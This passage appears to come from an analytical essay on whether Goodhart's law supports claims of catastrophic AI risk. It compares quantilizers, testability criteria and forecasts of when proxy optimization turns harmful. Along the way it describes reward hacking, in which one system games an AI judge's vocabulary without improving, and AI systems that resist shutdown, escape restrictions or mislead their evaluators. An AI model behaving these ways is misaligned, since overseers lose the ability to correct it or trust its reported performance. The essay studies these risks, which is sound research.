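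This defence has force, but it still requires a rough estimate of where the turning point is. Suppose each further step of optimization gains 1 unit, and passing the turning point permanently loses 1,000 units. If the turning point is equally likely to come at any of the next 100 steps, the next step has a 1% chance of passing it and loses about 9 units on average. If it is equally likely to come at any of the next 100,000 steps, the next step gains about 0.99 units on average. The developer should therefore stop in the first case and continue in the second, even though nobody can locate the turning point in either.

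Without a range, the reasoning also applies at every level of optimization, including levels that developers passed long ago without disaster. Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation* describes a similar argument that applies however little AI has spread. In it, Durham researcher Dr Kelters argues that, since nobody can know how much AI is too much, people should act on the rule "the less AI the better!"

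Maier and colleagues propose stopping training early, to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. But the margin has to be measured from the turning point, and they hold that nobody knows where that is.

One kind of limit avoids this difficulty. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016, and Cross and colleagues suggest it as one way forward. A quantilizer chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the single best. If it chooses from the top tenth, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was originally. If one in a million of the original actions would be disastrous, the risk can rise to at most one in 100,000, even if the proxy gives every disastrous action a perfect score.

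Choosing from the top tenth applies 2.3 nats of pressure. A rule that capped the divergence at 2.3 nats, but put no other limit on how the system chose, would allow the same risk to rise to about 20%. The designer of a quantilizer needs a reasonably safe set of actions to start from and an estimate of how often they go wrong, but she doesn't need to know where the proxy fails. This supports limiting optimization without assuming that the harmful case is the default.

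### A danger nobody should test directly

Kovarik and colleagues ask what could count as evidence for their much more extreme hypothesis about human extinction. A direct test would be too dangerous, and they think even indirect experiments typically require building powerful AI. That leaves theoretical models, so they try to work out what an informative model must contain.

They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved before the rocket arrives. Alice and Bob don't need a perfect model of space travel to examine his argument, but a model in which the Moon stands still is useless, however accurate it is otherwise.

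Kovarik and colleagues apply the same test to the argument for extinction and arrive at five conditions.

| An informative model must | Something that falls short |
|---|---|
| Aim to be a reasonably accurate picture of its subject | Chess as a model of a medieval war |
| Build the things people value out of simpler parts | A game with one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
| Let the agent change or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference centre full of inert objects |
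| Contain outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat race in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| Contain at least one way round restrictions on the agent | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |

They illustrate the last condition with a robot that is told to stay inside a chalk circle but could rub out the chalk. A model that allows no escape can't show whether restrictions would hold.

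A rigorous proof also requires experts to work out a nearly optimal strategy for each goal they want to study, and to prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world. Since each of the five conditions seems to make a model more complicated, a model that meets them all may be too complicated for such a proof. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger might be real and still be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

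Their conclusion is tentative. They don't prove that every model meeting the conditions must be intractable, and they suggest that researchers might divide the problem into parts and study each in a simpler model. If they are right, though, the lack of a mathematical proof that AI is dangerous is poor evidence that it is safe and no evidence that it is dangerous, since nobody could have produced such a proof whether or not the danger is real.

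### Dangerous to test, or impossible to lose?

A claim isn't necessarily immunized against counterexamples just because we can't test it directly. For example, nobody should start a nuclear war to find out whether the smoke would cool the planet. But scientists can calculate how much cooling a given amount of soot should cause, and check parts of the calculation by tracking smoke from large forest fires. They can also say what evidence would show that the claim is wrong.

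Danger is the only obstacle to testing the claim if its defenders can name a result that would change their minds. If they would instead answer any good result by saying that the goal was an exception or that the system needed more optimization, the claim would be untestable even if the test were safe.

The extinction hypothesis has some of both problems. Its loose wording and the lack of an upper bound on optimization would let someone give either answer. People who use the hypothesis to argue for a policy needn't test the most extreme levels of optimization, because that would be dangerous, but they should still say what they expect to happen at lower levels. Researchers could safely check, for example, whether simulated agents with different goals all try to gather resources, and whether restrictions that work on a weak agent also work on a stronger one.

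### Critics who point to the record so far

Some critics consider this failure to make early predictions fatal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that a theory of how training shapes AI is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems. They are criticizing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and don't discuss Goodhart's law by name. They wrote for the AI company Mechanize, and say their critics expect its work to destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral.

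Barnett and colleagues think developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing a version, watching for problems and correcting them. They say this is how language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, like that of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world. They accept reward hacking as one of the more plausible future risks because it already happens.

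Their objection is good against the bare limit claim, which predicts nothing about GPT-5, but weaker against a theory that predicts harmless failures first. Marklund and colleagues say that most known reward hacking is benign and that developers can typically fix it by changing the objective. They attribute catastrophe to extraordinary competence, so they too would expect such fixes to work on weak systems.

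The record since GPT-1 therefore gives little reason to prefer one view over the other. Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty, because the fact that correction has worked so far doesn't show that it will keep working once systems can resist it. Evidence would help more if the two sides predicted different things about the next few models. For instance, if correction is becoming harder, each round should leave more failures that developers discover only after release, even when they search just as thoroughly before it.

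Neth explains why correction might become harder. Stopping whenever things get worse makes sense if somebody can tell that they are, but the harm may be delayed, or people may blame it on something else, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth also argues that AI is more worrying than ordinary targets because developers optimize AI systems very hard and a system used worldwide can do more damage than one person.

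Maier and colleagues name automated AI research as a possible route to loss of control. The podcast host Tom Reed uses Goodhart's law to reach a nearly opposite conclusion. He argues that automated AI research won't quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything, because it will run short of reliable signals of progress. In his view, an isolated data centre of brilliant AI researchers would produce only what he calls a "Goodhart Singularity".

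The two arguments concern different goals. In Reed's, the goal is general ability, and he expects systems to improve on their measures without becoming much more capable overall. In Maier and colleagues', the goal is whatever the developer intended, and they expect systems to become more capable of pursuing something else. Anyone who cites Goodhart's law in this debate has to say which discrepancy will grow, because a system that is good only at passing tests is much less dangerous than a capable one with the wrong aims.

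### What a testable version has to state

Anyone who wants to use the law in an argument about AI should state six things before seeing the results:

1. which proxies the claim covers
2. how to measure the goal separately from the proxy
3. what scale measures the optimization pressure
4. which of the five outcomes, from rising in step with the proxy to falling below the starting level, counts as a failure
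5. where the turning point should lie, or how often failures should occur
6. in which cases no failure should occur.

The separate measure of the goal is often the hardest part to get right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that looked for defects while a second AI model judged its explanations. A change to the system's instructions raised the explanations' pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the system had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. Its precision in identifying defects didn't change. Without the precision figure, the new instructions would have looked like a large improvement. Wahi adds that even an independent measure, such as expert review, is imperfect, so a study should specify exactly what it measures.

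Predictions about when performance will start to fall need equal care, because the KL divergence at that point can differ widely between experiments. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained to reason about law. The model's accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, although the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. In OpenAI's early work, performance typically started to fall at about 10 nats.

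As reported, these turning points differ by a factor of more than a thousand. But training software often records the average divergence per token (a word or part of a word) instead of the total for an answer. If it did so here, a 300-token answer would have diverged by about 2 nats in total at the 45th step. A prediction that the turning point lies below 1 nat could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether divergence is measured per token or per answer.

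A testable version of the law also needs exceptions that people can identify beforehand. In a simple example from Wahi, a proxy always overstates the goal by the same amount. It is inaccurate but ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can't systematically harm the goal. Drawing on work by Khalaf and colleagues, Wahi lists four things that can happen to the goal under an imperfect proxy: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline at once, or decline and then improve. A version of the law that allows all four doesn't predict which will happen.

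Some defenders have begun to say which situations are dangerous. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study rewards that mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. They give an example in which even a slight mix-up leads to very poor results, and use it to identify the properties that make an environment this sensitive. For instance, a department head who values grant money only because it pays for research might reward it a little for its own sake and end up with a department that only applies for grants. A theory of this kind can be wrong about which environments are sensitive.

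### Three versions compared

The limit claim is that every imperfect proxy, under enough optimization, eventually makes the goal fall below its peak.

The law could predict that, on tasks developers score automatically, such as writing programs that pass tests, a stronger model's real performance will fall below its peak on more tasks than a weaker model's will. To test this, researchers would give both models the same amount of training on each task, and experts would judge at several points during training how well each model did the real task.

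A quantitative claim could start from Aouad and colleagues, who prove a limit on how much improvement a set of comparisons can support and construct a case that comes close to it. These results suggest that each tenfold increase in comparisons should move the turning point by between 1.15 and 2.3 nats. If the goal peaks at 4 nats with a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons, it should peak between 6.3 and 8.6 nats with one trained on 300,000. Best-of-n sampling can reach 10 nats, so a goal that was still rising there would contradict the claim, as would one that peaked at 5. Their experiments concern the height of the peak, so this prediction about its location still needs a test.

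| Does the claim state | Limit | Comparative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxies it covers? | Yes, all imperfect ones | Yes, automatic scores | Yes, reward models of one design |
| A separate measure of the goal? | No | Yes, expert judgement | Yes, a larger reward model |
| A scale of pressure? | No | Partly, since equal training may not apply equal pressure | Yes, nats of best-of-n sampling |
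| What counts as failure? | Yes, falling below the peak | Yes, falling below the peak | Yes, falling below the peak |
| A range or failure rate? | No | Partly, only which model fails more often | Yes, 6.3 to 8.6 nats |
| Where to expect no failure? | No | No | Yes, below that range, or if the proxy ranks answers perfectly |
| What must one assume to apply it to future AI? | Nothing more | That the trend continues | That real goals, other training methods and stronger systems behave similarly |

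The claims become easier to test from left to right, but harder to apply to future AI. The limit claim covers a superintelligent system directly, but no successful use of a proxy can refute it. An experiment could refute the quantitative claim within weeks, but a successful test would support it only for small reward models whose "goal" is another model's score.

Testing the narrow claim doesn't establish the wide one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the curves that Gao and colleagues found and comments, "This proves Goodhart's law", followed by Strathern's sentence about every measure that becomes a target. The curves are good evidence about the reward models in that experiment, but they can't prove a universal claim about measures, especially one that the ImageNet and Kaggle results contradict.

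### Extending the evidence to stronger systems

A curve that fits the data very well can still predict poorly beyond them. For Aouad and colleagues' smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm and the plain logarithm fitted the results almost equally well between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If two such curves agree at both ends of that range and are extended to a million times as much data, the first predicts a further gain about 1.6 times as large as the whole gain in the experiment, and the second about 2.2 times.

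Extending the result to stronger systems is riskier than extending it to more data, because the system changes. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, the true reward sometimes fell suddenly as networks grew, and extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted these drops.

The best evidence for extending a claim would be a series of forecasts, each made before researchers moved to a larger model or applied more optimization pressure. Researchers would have to publish the failed forecasts as well as the correct ones. Five correct forecasts in a row, each for a model ten times as large as the last, would be a better reason to trust the sixth than any number of curves fitted after the results were known.

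Researchers would also need to replace the stand-in goal with something closer to what people want, and their claim should hold for more than one way of optimizing. Wahi compares training a model, choosing among its answers and rewriting its instructions, and shows that how far each method can move the model from its original behaviour isn't enough to rank the methods by vulnerability. A developer therefore can't assume that a turning point measured with best-of-n sampling applies to a system that rewrites its own instructions.

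It would help to know why progress toward the goal reverses, as well as at what point. If the cause is a wide angle between proxy and goal, as in the small worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, researchers can estimate the angle for a new system before optimizing it. If the cause is rare but enormous errors, they need to search for those errors instead. A curve fitted without knowing the cause might stop predicting accurately when the cause changes.

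The measure of the goal must also remain reliable as systems become stronger. If a system learns to mislead the experts who judge it, the experts may report steady improvement while its performance on the goal gets worse. Researchers can check for this by planting known faults in a sample of the system's work and recording how many the experts find. If the experts catch 95% of the faults in one model's work but only 60% in the next model's, a good score from them is much weaker evidence that the second model's proxy still works.

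Successful forecasts would refute the premise that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, at least for the systems they covered. They might also give developers a better reason to limit optimization than Maier and colleagues do. A developer who expects harm between 6 and 9 nats can stop at 5 and explain why. If the forecast changes to between 60 and 90 nats, she has a reason to continue.
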